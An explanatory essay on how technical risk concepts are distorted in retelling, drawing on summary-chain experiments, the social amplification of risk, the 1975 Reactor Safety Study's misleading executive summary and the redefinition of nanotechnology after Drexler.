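# How technical ideas about AI risk are distorted as they spread into industry and politics

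## What happens to a technical idea when it is passed on

Research on AI risk examines how AI systems could cause serious harm by accident, through misuse or by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Most of its terms and results first appeared in technical papers and in essays with few readers. Companies, journalists and politicians now use the same terms to describe products, report events and draft laws, but they often mean something different from what the researchers meant. Something similar happened earlier in nuclear engineering and climate science.

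"Vibe coding" is a recent, minor example. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the phrase early in 2025 for programming in which a person lets a language model write the code and does not review the result. Within weeks, people were using it for any programming in which a model writes code, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) complained in *Semantic Diffusion*. Someone who learns that a hospital vibe-coded its booking system has reason to worry if the phrase is used in Karpathy's sense, since nobody has checked the code, but learns almost nothing about whether the system is safe if it is used in the wider sense.

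### Four forms of distortion

Distortion here means a change to a technical idea that would lead a reader to a conclusion the original source does not support. It takes four main forms.

A condition is dropped when someone repeats a result without the assumptions or setting it depends on. In 2006 researchers on a large American trial, the Women's Health Initiative, reported that a diet with less fat and more fruit, vegetables and grains had little effect on certain diseases in women aged 50 to 79. According to *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019), the news coverage overwhelmingly told the public that food had little to do with health. A term widens when people apply it to more things, or milder ones, than its definition covered, as they have with "vibe coding".

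In a substitution, people keep the term but use it for a different thing. Willison coined "prompt injection" for planting instructions in material that an AI system will process, such as a web page, but many people now take it to mean jailbreaking, in which users get a model to break its own rules. In a certainty shift, people repeat a claim with more or less certainty than its source expressed. For example, a toxicologist writes that a chemical may cause cancer, and a headline writer drops the "may". One retelling can easily contain two or three of these distortions.

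Every retelling leaves something out, so omission alone is not distortion. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues graded summaries for accuracy, they had to decide whether a summary that mentions a thousand participants partly preserves or contradicts the fact that a study had 1,067. By the definition above, the rounding is fair simplification, because a reader would draw the same conclusion from either number. But if a summary of the diet trial omits the women's ages, a man of thirty may conclude that the result applies to him.

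It is also not distortion when specialists revise an idea themselves. Astronomers, who were responsible for the definition of "planet", changed it in 2006 and gave their reasons in public. Newspapers that then stopped counting Pluto as a planet were following their source. Distortion is harder to identify when specialists disagree among themselves, because there is no single original to compare with. This is the case with "alignment", the word for making an AI system pursue its intended goals.

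### Separating retelling from shortening

By the time a research paper reaches the public, several people have usually retold it in turn, each shortening it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a ten-page medical paper that becomes a one-page press release, then half a page in a newspaper, then a tweet. The tweet will differ from the paper, but it is hard to tell whether the retelling or the shortening caused the differences. With real news, it is often hard even to tell which earlier version a journalist read.

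They therefore built the chains themselves. They took 16 abstracts of about 2,000 characters each from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, four each on vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and nutrition. A paid online worker cut an abstract to about 1,000 characters, and the next worker, who saw only that summary, cut it to 500. Others continued to 250, 125 and 64 characters, roughly the length of a headline. Each abstract went through eight such chains. For comparison, workers also summarized each abstract directly from the original, eight times at each of the five lengths.

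One 64-character summary comes at the end of a chain of five people, and another is written by one person directly from the original. Both are the same length, so if the first is less accurate, the retelling must be the cause. The workers summarize the text because, if asked to rephrase it at constant length, they could just copy it.

To measure accuracy, the researchers broke each abstract into short factual statements about the participants, treatment, outcomes and conclusion. Three workers compared each statement with every summary and graded it A (fully present), B (essence present but much detail missing), C (missing or insufficient) or D (contradicted). The researchers then reviewed all the grades, paying most attention to the third of cases where the three workers were not unanimous.

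The chains did worse than direct summaries of the same length, especially on the conclusion, which was correct about 25 percentage points less often. That is the paper's headline figure, but its breakdown by length gives the gap for fully preserved conclusions only as greater than 15 points, so 25 is best treated as a rough estimate. At 64 characters, the chains tended to keep peripheral details rather than the conclusion. Of the statements preserved in full, 29% were about the participants and only 4% were about the conclusion, compared with 14% and 13% in the direct summaries.

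One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. In one chain of summaries, this qualification gradually became less clear until the last summary contradicted the study, although nobody in the chain had intended to mislead.

The researchers also tracked key phrases separately from facts. With each step along a chain, the phrases that remained became more likely to survive the next step, while the remaining facts became less likely to. A summary can therefore keep a study's technical terms after losing its finding, and a reader who recognises the terms has little reason to suspect the loss.

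Retelling sometimes did little harm. Workers who received the best available summary from the previous step preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as people working from the original abstract, probably because a clear 500-character text is easier to summarise than 2,000 characters of jargon. The exceptions were the general conclusion and the main description of the treatment. Among workers summarising the original, those who did well on a quiz about the topic lost fewer facts. In the chains, knowledge of the topic made no significant difference to how many facts were lost, presumably because even a knowledgeable reader cannot restore what an earlier one has removed. Summaries that kept more of the source's key terms also lost less in the later steps.

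The workers were laypeople summarising medicine in good faith, with no reason to slant their summaries. Journalists and political staff have different skills and motives, and studies of real press releases come closer to their working conditions. But the study does show that honest retelling alone can damage a text's main point.

### What remains of a warning

Conclusions about danger may spread differently from other conclusions, because a listener can forget the details and still remember being worried. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) tested this in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*. Instead of written summaries, they used conversations about triclosan, a widely used and controversial antibacterial agent in soaps and toothpastes.

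The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles from the first page of Google's results on triclosan. A second person then came in, and the two discussed triclosan for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on. There were 15 chains of 7 to 12 people, and the analysis covered up to the first ten positions in each. Almost none of the participants had heard of triclosan before.

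The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the transcripts and followed each one down the chains. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 of them. Thirteen of those reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all three altered. Later participants introduced seven others, two of which also reached the end. The chains' messages also became less alike: at the first position, an average of 53% of the information in one chain's message was absent from another's, and by the tenth the average was 87%. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding.

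The researchers also marked each sentence as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan. Both warnings and reassurances became fewer, but reassurances disappeared faster. On the curves fitted to the data, the tenth conversation contained about 24% as many negative sentences as the first and about 11% as many positive ones. People near the end of a chain therefore heard fewer warnings than those at the start, but more warnings for each reassurance.

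Part of the explanation lies with the speakers. Those who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to filter out the positive statements and pass on the negative ones, and less worried speakers tended to do the reverse. The correlation was modest, at 0.25. Listeners in turn moved toward what they heard, which Moussaïd and colleagues describe with a simple formula:

new concern = old concern + s × (message signal − old concern)

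Concern is measured from 0 to 1. The message signal is the share of negative sentences among those that are negative or positive, and *s* is how far a listener's concern moves toward that signal, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In the experiment, *s* was about 0.45. A person who starts at 0.4 and hears a message with a signal of 0.8 therefore moves to 0.58, then passes on a message that reflects this new level of concern.

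People varied so much within and between chains that the researchers used computer simulation to see where this loop leads. When they gave a balanced message to a simulated population of very worried people, the message soon came to match what those people had believed at the start, and in the long run the original had no effect on their opinions. After 50 retellings, most simulated messages had become either strongly alarming or strongly reassuring. The process tends to exaggerate whatever the group already thinks, whether that is alarm or reassurance, at least under the model's simple rule for how people alter messages.

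One weakness of the triclosan result is that the articles participants read may have leaned toward alarm from the start. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) used a later, one-step version of the task in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*. They counted the sentences in their triclosan articles and found that 36% were negative, 9% positive and 55% neutral. Participants who had not undergone a stress test then wrote messages that were 43% negative, 13% positive and 44% neutral. The neutral share fell in that single step, but the ratio of negative to positive content did not rise. The study did confirm that people who were more concerned beforehand wrote more negative messages.

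*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) started with balanced texts and tracked how messages changed as they passed along 14 chains of eight people. Half of the chains wrote about nuclear energy and half about food additives. The nuclear messages grew more negative along the chain, while the messages about additives showed no significant trend, so the drift toward alarm seems to depend on how frightening the subject is to begin with.

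They also tested whether reintroducing the original articles would help. At the sixth position each chain split in two, and the participant on one side received the original articles along with the latest message. With the articles, 20% of statements became distorted at this step, compared with 61% without them. But the nuclear messages remained more negative than they had been at the start, and the two sides did not differ significantly in negativity. This suggests that correcting the facts does not necessarily remove a negative impression, although with only seven nuclear chains the test could have missed a moderate improvement.

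Accounts of the triclosan experiment have themselves left out one of its conditions, that participants talked in pairs, in person. The headline in Popular Science, *Learning About Health On Social Media Makes Risks Seem Riskier*, presented the result as a finding about social media, although the article underneath described the conversations correctly. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a review by specialists of research in the field, similarly credited the experiment with explaining how social media distorts accounts of risk. People online can forward a text without changing a word, so the result may or may not apply there.

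### Social amplification, concept creep and semantic diffusion

Three existing ideas each describe part of what happens when a technical idea is passed on. The most ambitious is the social amplification of risk. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn et al., 1988) proposed it to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes provoke very strong public reactions. The paper describes a network of "amplification stations", including scientists, public agencies, news media, activist groups and circles of friends, which strengthen some signals about a risk, weaken others and pass on the result. The effects can then spread beyond the product or company where the problem began. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all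 producers then fell by more than a quarter. Stations can also mute a risk, and the paper gives smoking and indoor radon as examples of serious hazards that drew little public interest.

In this account, the alteration can begin with the experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide while the public was intensely concerned about food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on exposure through food and groundwater, although it knew that leaded gasoline was also a significant source. As a result, journalists and politicians heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about exposure through the air.

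Kasperson and colleagues also deny that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, since public reactions help determine how much harm a hazard does. Critics have nevertheless objected that the framework treats the expert view as correct. The definition of distortion above avoids this objection because it compares a later statement with an earlier one and does not depend on how large the risk really is. A retelling can therefore distort a source that was itself wrong. Other critics say that nobody can test the framework. In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues call it a conceptual framework, not a theory, and it has proved more useful for organising the history of a controversy than for predicting one. It explains the size and spread of a reaction better than it explains a change in a word's meaning.

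The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the way psychology's terms for harm, such as "abuse", "trauma" and "bullying", have come to cover more and more. They spread sideways to new kinds of case, as when "bullying" was extended from the schoolyard to the office, and downward to milder ones, as when a single unkind act comes to count. Both are widening in the sense defined above. Haslam found much of this in the academic literature itself, so concept creep can also come from researchers revising their own field's concepts, and each case needs checking to see whether it did.

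Martin Fowler, a writer on programming, coined the term "semantic diffusion" in 2006 for what happens when a well-defined word spreads to people who don't take care to follow its definition. His examples, as van Gurp (2006) noted in *semantic diffusion*, were "web 2.0" and "agile", the name for a family of methods that develop software in short, frequently revised steps. The idea accounts for both widening and substitution. It doesn't require bad faith, because the chances for error grow as more people repeat a term.

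Popularity is one cause, but people also have a reason to stretch a word when it flatters them. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software professionals, pointed out that nobody wants to be "not agile" and that there is no scale for measuring agility, so everyone can claim it. van Gurp saw the same happen with "software architecture", which every firm that cared about its reputation soon claimed to have.

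Fowler thought that terms could recover their meaning. According to *Semantic Diffusion* (2026), another developer's note on his essay, he believed that two older programming terms, "object-oriented" and "patterns", had recovered because people kept restating what they meant. In *The State of Agile Software in 2018* (2018), he therefore urged his colleagues to defend the old label rather than coin a new one. This is a practitioner's judgement about his own field, unsupported by any controlled comparison.

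### Five questions for each case

Laboratory chains leave out most of what makes distortion matter in politics. Participants in the triclosan study received 15 euros whatever they said, and no law or budget depended on their conversations. Studying what these experiments leave out requires real cases. Cases as different as a 1975 reactor safety study, the funding of nanotechnology, a 2018 climate report and the vocabulary of AI risk can be compared using five questions.

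1. What did the source say, including its conditions and its stated degree of certainty? Without this there is nothing to compare a later version with.
2. Who changed it? The answer may be a journalist or a minister, but it may also be the researchers themselves, in a summary or a press release.
3. What did they gain? Some people gain money or votes from a change, others only a shorter sentence, and a gain does not prove that anyone intended to mislead.
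4. What decision turned on the change? A wrong phrase in a speech may alter nothing, and a government may have wanted the same policy anyway. The test is whether an accurate version would have made that decision harder to justify.
5. Did anyone correct it, and did the correction reach the people who had acted on the wrong version? An erratum in a journal does little for a legislator who only ever saw the headline.

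## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and its summary

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely serious accidents were at American nuclear power plants and how much harm they would do. Congress would soon have to decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, and the agency wanted a basis for its advice. A 1957 government study had estimated how bad an accident could be but had hardly considered how likely one was.

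About 60 people worked on the new study, which took three years and cost about four million dollars. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) bears the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's name because the commission took over as regulator in January 1975, before the work was complete. Engineers usually call it by its report number, WASH-1400.

A reactor can release large amounts of radioactivity only if the fuel in its core melts. The fuel can melt even after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive fragments in it keep producing heat for a long time. Plants therefore have several backup cooling systems, and a core melts only if several things go wrong together. This had never happened in about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), so Rasmussen had no accidents to count, but he had records of how often pumps, valves and switches fail.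 Using these records was difficult because a modern reactor has thousands of safety components, as Wellock (2021) explains in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

### From failure rates to an accident probability

The team used two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from a failure that engineers want to avoid and works backwards to its possible causes. The report's own example is a loss of electric power to the safety equipment. The equipment needs alternating current to run and direct current for the controls that switch it on, so losing either one is enough. If each fails with a probability of 0.001, the chance of losing power is very nearly the sum:

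0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002

Alternating current can come from the public grid or from the plant's own diesel generators, so it fails only if both do. Suppose the grid is down one time in 50 and the diesels fail one time in 20 (both figures are invented). The chance of losing both is then 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000, which is the 0.001 in the sum above. The engineer continues down the tree until every branch ends in a part whose failure rate is known.

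An event tree runs forwards. It starts from an initial fault and branches at each safety system, according to whether that system works. In one of the study's sequences, the fault was a power cut. Records suggested that a plant would lose grid power about 0.2 times a year. When it did, the backup system that supplies cooling water would fail with a probability of 0.00015. The chance that the grid would still be down after about an hour, too late to restart the normal system, was 0.2. Multiplying the three gives the probability of a core melt by this route:

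0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per reactor-year

That is about one in 170,000. In roughly half of these cases, power would return in time to run the equipment that traps radioactivity inside the containment building, the strong shell around the reactor. In about 60% of the rest, pressure would burst the building and cause one of the larger releases. The probability of a larger release happening this way is therefore about 0.000002.

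Multiplying probabilities gives the right answer only if each one allows for the failures before it. When grid power was available, the backup water system failed with a probability of 0.00004. Without the grid, some of its pumps depended on the diesels, and the probability rose to 0.00015. An engineer who overlooked this link would have underestimated the probability of the accident by a factor of almost four. Failures that share a cause, known as common-mode failures, are the main trap in this kind of analysis, because nobody can prove they have found them all.

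The team screened thousands of accident sequences for two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. It combined the important ones to estimate a probability of about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. It then worked through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population to estimate deaths.

### The meteorite comparison

The report came with a 12-page executive summary, written for people who would not read the rest. It contains these probabilities, for one reactor and for the 100 that the United States expected to have by about 1980:

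| Outcome | One reactor, per year | 100 reactors, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3,000,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Right after the last of these figures, the summary says that it equals the probability of a meteor striking an American population center and killing 1,000 people. A table on the next page gives both probabilities as one in a million per year.

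The chance of a core melt among 100 reactors is 100 × 1/20,000, or 1 in 200 per year, which is 5,000 times the chance in the meteor comparison. Over ten years, the chance of at least one core melt is 1 − (199/200)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 20.

Both figures can be right, because they concern different outcomes. For a core melt to kill 1,000 people quickly, a great deal of radioactivity has to escape, in bad weather, while the wind is blowing toward a crowded area. The team expected this in only one of every 5,000 core melts. But a reader who remembers the meteor comparison and forgets that it applies only to accidents that kill 1,000 people will conclude that reactors practically never melt down. That condition is easy to drop because the meteor is much more memorable than the number of deaths.

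The comparison also depends on counting only early deaths, those within about a year of the accident. A separate table gives cancer deaths as a yearly rate. An accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor-year would cause 170 cancer deaths a year in a population of ten million that normally has 17,000. According to the main report, this rate would last from about the tenth year after the accident to the fortieth, so the total would be about 5,100 deaths (170 × 30). With 100 reactors running, the annual chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000. If cancer deaths are included, a reactor accident that kills more than 1,000 people is therefore at least 100 times as likely as the meteor strike.

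The comparison leaves out cancers because, according to a footnote on the summary's first page, there were no comparable figures for delayed deaths from other kinds of accident. That justifies comparing only early deaths, but neither the sentence about the meteor nor the table after it mentions this limit.

Both also leave out the uncertainty. According to notes under the summary's graphs, the nuclear probabilities could be five times higher or lower. The meteorite figure was also calculated, since no such strike is on record. The team divided a 1968 estimate for the whole world by 16, because the United States has about 6% of the earth's land. Both figures were therefore theoretical estimates of events that had never happened, although a reader could easily take them for measured risks.

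The summary was also selective about which findings it presented as new. It said that accidents would do less harm than earlier studies had led people to believe, but did not say that they were also more likely than people had been told. Experts had often quoted a core-melt probability of one in a million per reactor-year, and the study's figure was 50 times higher. The last chapter of the main report makes this comparison and describes the study's figure as "somewhat higher".

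### How officials and industry used the study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced the report on October 30, 1975, in a press release that Hendrie (1979), later the agency's chairman, quoted in a policy statement to Congress. The press release dropped another condition. According to the summary, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people, but the press release described nuclear plants as "about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents", with no mention of large numbers. The chairman at the time called the report "soundly based and impressive" and its estimate of the risk objective and meaningful.

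Rasmussen's team had been more careful about whether the risks were acceptable. They wrote in both the summary and the main report that they made no judgment on this, because it was for society to decide. Some people used the study to make that judgment anyway. An article that re-examined the study was titled *Nuclear power: safe by any measure*. The 1975 study could not have supported so broad a claim, because the team had written that they could not compare nuclear and other risks for delayed illness.

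It is harder to identify a decision that depended on the summary. Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act in December 1975, two months after the report came out. An accurate summary that put the annual chance of a core melt at 1 in 200 would have given opponents a better argument. But Congress had already extended the act once, in 1965, without such a study, and would quite possibly have done so again.

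Opponents of nuclear power attacked the study itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged it at book length. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the commission, wrote to it with misgivings, especially about the executive summary. In July 1977 the commission appointed seven people to review the study, led by the physicist Harold Lewis of the University of California at Santa Barbara. The group included past critics and past defenders of the study.

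### The Lewis review

After a year's work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that the study's error ranges were "greatly understated". They could not say by how much, and they could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low because they had found mistakes in both directions. The study's team had probably missed some common-mode failures, which would make accidents look too rare. It had also not accounted for operators improvising in an emergency, as they did during a serious cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, which would make accidents look too frequent.

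In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis corrected an easy misreading of this finding, that reactors were more dangerous than Rasmussen had thought. He said his group was sure that the study greatly understated the uncertainty, but had no reason to think that it overstated or understated the risk. He believed that Rasmussen agreed.

Some of the uncertainty came from the failure rates in the trees, many of which could be wrong by a factor of 3 or 10 in either direction, and a few by a factor of 30. The final probabilities nevertheless had a stated uncertainty of a factor of only 5 in either direction. Combining many figures partly cancels out their random errors, but it doesn't correct for an overlooked cause of failure. Lewis and colleagues also found that the team had used some wrong statistical methods. They were not convinced that fires,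 earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study implied.

They did not object to expert judgment in itself. They noted that the final odds on racehorses are only opinions, yet match the results remarkably well over many races. But people who set odds see the results of thousands of races, whereas no nuclear engineer had seen a core melt in a commercial reactor.

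The reviewers called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". They wrote that the public and policymakers read it far more than any other part, but that it did not convey the full consequences of an accident or stress the uncertainty enough. When Lewis presented the findings to the commission, he said, by Hendrie's account, that it was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, rather than a summary, and that it should not have been attached to the report.

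That is a little harsh, since the main report has a chapter of the same comparisons, including a graph with meteorites on it, and every figure in the summary's meteor sentence is also in the report. The summary claims more than the report because of what it includes and where, with the reassuring comparisons in the text and the limits on them in footnotes and separate tables. A journalist who copied the comparison word for word would have quoted an official source accurately and still misled readers. In the retelling experiments described earlier, the first person in each chain started from the original, but here most people started from a version that was already distorted.

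The reviewers thought much better of the method, which they called sound. They urged the commission to use it more widely and more quickly, especially to compare one kind of accident with another. Such comparisons can be useful even when the estimate of total risk is unreliable. For example, Rasmussen's team had found that if two particular valves failed in a pressurized-water reactor, radioactivity could escape directly outside the containment building, and calculated that monthly testing would make this about 20 times less likely. By 1978 the affected plants had dealt with the problem.

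One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, added in a footnote that he doubted anyone could use the method to show, with high confidence, that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had established. A few hundred reactor-years without an accident can rule out a rate of one in 50, but cannot distinguish one in 20,000 from one in 2,000.

The electricity industry's research institute defended the numbers. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, they could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four, but were more likely too pessimistic. The institute agreed with Lewis's group on most other issues, so the dispute was mainly about how much confidence to place in the total.

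### The withdrawal and Three Mile Island

On January 18, 1979, more than three years after the study was published, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of its executive summary. This was the first numbered point in the commission's announcement. The commission also said that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, and it accepted that the outside review before publication had been inadequate.

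The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made an unusual effort to send the correction to people who had the original study. According to Hendrie, staff had to send the Lewis review and the new policy statement to everyone known to have received the study, in the United States and abroad. They could distribute the summary in future only with both documents attached. They also had to check which past licensing decisions had relied on the study's figures. These steps could reach engineers and officials, but not people who had only heard that a reactor accident was as unlikely as a meteor strike.

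Ten weeks later, on March 28, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open, and coolant drained out. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. The containment building held, most of the radioactivity stayed inside it, and nobody died at the time.

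Anyone who knew only the meteor comparison would have thought this accident practically impossible. By the summary's core-melt figure, it was unlikely but not astonishing. American utilities had by then run large reactors for a little over 300 reactor-years. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one in 300 is 1.5%. At five times that rate, the upper end of the study's range, it is about 7%. A single accident cannot show which rate was right, but it makes the higher ones more believable. The death toll matched the prediction in the summary's table of the most likely consequences of a core melt, which was fewer than one death.

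The strongest point in favor of the Reactor Safety Study is that it identified the kind of accident that later happened at Three Mile Island. Most safety work at the time concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The main report put the probability of a core melt from a large break in a pressurized-water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, at about 3 in a million per year. For leaks through a hole between half an inch and two inches wide, the figure was about 20 in a million, the largest contribution of any cause. The report also warned that one stage of emergency cooling depended on operators setting valves correctly, and that human error accounted for most of that stage's chance of failure. Its list of possible faults included a relief valve that opens and does not close again.

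The executive summary contains none of this ranking. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and rules did not adequately reflect the study's findings on small leaks, human error and unplanned shutdowns. These findings could have helped to prevent an accident, but they received the least publicity. There is no evidence that the summary caused the commission to neglect them, and its engineers had the full report.

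The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept using the study's method after the dispute over the summary. In April 1989 it published a draft successor to the study, covering five plants, and had outside experts review the draft because it intended to base policy on the results. In a later booklet on the history of WASH-1400, commission officials called probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for Rasmussen's approach, one of their most powerful tools for writing safety rules.

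## How funders and companies redefined nanotechnology

People repeated a real figure from the *Reactor Safety Study* without its limits, but in the case of nanotechnology, the word itself changed meaning. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made the word famous in the 1980s as a name for building things molecule by molecule, and warned that the machines that did this could be extremely dangerous. By 2006 the US government was using the word for a wide range of research on very small structures, and a German company had put "nano" on a bathroom spray.

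The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used the word "nanotechnology" before Drexler did, in 1974, for machining materials to extremely fine tolerances. But Drexler's meaning was the one that reached the public, along with his warning.

### Machines that place molecules

Chemists usually make a new molecule by mixing ingredients in a liquid, where some happen to collide at the right angle and with enough energy to react. In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) proposed tiny machines that would instead hold reactive molecules in the right position and push them together. His main evidence was that living cells already contain molecular machines. Ribosomes build proteins one unit at a time from genetic instructions, and some bacteria swim with a rotary motor.

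Engineers would first learn to design proteins that fold into a chosen shape. They would use these proteins to build simple machines that could work only in water and at moderate temperatures. Those machines would then use stiffer materials to build a second generation that could work at low pressure and in extreme heat or cold.

In 1981 nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold, so even the first step of this plan seemed impossible. Drexler replied that engineers need only some proteins that fold predictably. Proteins are built from 20 common amino acids, so a chain of 1,000 amino acids has 20<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>1300</sup>, possible sequences. Even if only one in 10<sup>700</sup> folds predictably, that leaves 10<sup>600</sup> that do. This calculation does not show that anyone could find a useful one, but chemists later did. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize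 in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer.

The later steps have had no comparable success. Drexler argued for them by analogy with nature and existing technology, and twice warned readers not to underestimate the time and effort they would take. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) was much bolder. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) summarizes it as describing machines called assemblers that could build anything without pollution and give people something close to immortality. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) set out the physics of a desktop factory that would work on the same principle.

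### Gray goo and its conditions

A machine that can build almost anything can presumably build a copy of itself. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined one such machine in a bottle of chemicals, making a copy every 1,000 seconds. The copies make copies too, so the number doubles each time. Ten hours allows 36 doublings:

2<sup>36</sup> ≈ 69 billion machines

Drexler wrote that the self-copying machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, though they would run out of chemicals long before then. He used the name "gray goo" for what might happen if such machines escaped and could consume plants and animals to make more of themselves.

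A self-copying machine therefore poses this danger only if it also carries its own instructions and can find materials and energy in the open and survive there. If it runs only on a chemical its operators supply, it stops when the supply ends.

The factory in *Nanosystems* is fixed equipment with conveyors and computer control. It could make the parts for another factory, but nothing in it roams about or feeds on nature. By 1992, therefore, Drexler had described a way to get the benefits without free-living replicators, but the public mostly kept hearing about the replicators. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, used gray goo in a widely read Wired essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, to argue that scientists should give up some lines of research. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* is about a swarm of escaped nanomachines.

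### A definition by size

Two months before Joy's essay, the White House sent Congress a plan for a large research program, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000). Its definition of nanotechnology begins with the ability to work "at the molecular level, atom by atom", which sounds like Drexler. But it then describes the field by size, as work with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter) whose small size gives them new properties. A human hair is typically 50,000 to 100,000 nanometers wide.

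Grouping things this way makes scientific sense because quantum effects and surfaces matter much more at this scale, and familiar materials can behave in unfamiliar ways. But the definition also covers much of existing chemistry and materials science. The plan's examples included porous catalysts, already the basis of an industry worth more than $30 billion a year, and tires that contained clay particles instead of carbon black. Companies had developed both without any machine that places molecules. The plan's account of the field's origins credits the physicist Richard Feynman and the powerful microscopes of the 1980s, and does not mention Drexler.

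The new definition of nanotechnology covered many more things. For most purposes it also replaced the old one, because the government's nanotechnologists were working on catalysts and computer parts.

The definition also determined what counted as nanotechnology spending. An earlier survey put federal spending at $116 million in 1997, counting only work that made or used nanostructures. The National Science and Technology Council reported $270 million for 2000 but used a broader definition, so the two totals do not show how much the research had grown. The president asked for $495 million for 2001.

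The White House budget office then defined nanotechnology by size in its instructions to agencies. This did not require an executive order, unlike the US government's later redefinition of superintelligence. The National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) reported that the initiative's funding rose by about $140 million for 2002. Some of the officials who coordinated the program said that 25 to 30% of this, or $35 million to $42 million, came from relabeling or moving existing research money. For 2003, officials told the council that only two agencies' increases, which made up $24 million of a proposed $105 million rise, included any new money.

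### Smalley's fingers and Drexler's factory

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, was a leading advocate of the federal program. He said *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in the field. But in Scientific American in September 2001, he argued that assemblers were impossible. To control a reaction, he argued, a machine would need a separate "finger" to control each atom near the reaction site. Because the fingers are also made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger might not let go when it should.

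Drexler replied in an open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News published with three further letters in December 2003. In Baum's account of the exchange, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would move whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbors, and that enzymes and ribosomes show that precise chemistry does not require gripping each atom.

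Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison with enzymes but argued that enzymes work in water, so machines like them could never make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If the machines were to work without water, Smalley wrote, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries.

Drexler answered that his factory contained no enzymes. In a liquid, molecules meet at random, and the solvent and the enzyme's shape help produce the right reaction. The factory would instead control the molecules' positions, preventing unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart. He expected each device to perform millions of steps a second, as reliably as a computer switch. If a step produced the wrong molecule, the engineer would choose different ingredients or a different target.

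Smalley's best argument, made in his last letter, is that a mechanical arm can push two molecules together along only a few directions, while their atoms can rearrange in a great many ways. Something will react, but usually not as intended. He had seen no convincing evidence in Drexler's writings that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Smalley's argument about water was much weaker. Chemists routinely make compounds without water, and biochemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. Six months later, Drexler wrote in a letter that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion but of none who would endorse that argument. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had cofounded, reproduced the letter in *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004). The question about the short list remained open, because Drexler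 had calculations but no working system. Smalley, himself an expert, had given reasons to expect great difficulty, but he made a certainty shift toward reassurance when he told readers that there would be "no such monster" as a self-replicating mechanical nanobot.

Besides disputing the chemistry, Richard Smalley worried about how talk of self-replicating nanobots affected the public. Nearly half of the 30 Houston schoolchildren whose essays he read assumed that such machines were possible, and he accused Drexler and those around him of having "scared our children". He also feared that this talk would reduce public support for nanotechnology. Drexler thought that false reassurance would eventually produce a worse backlash.

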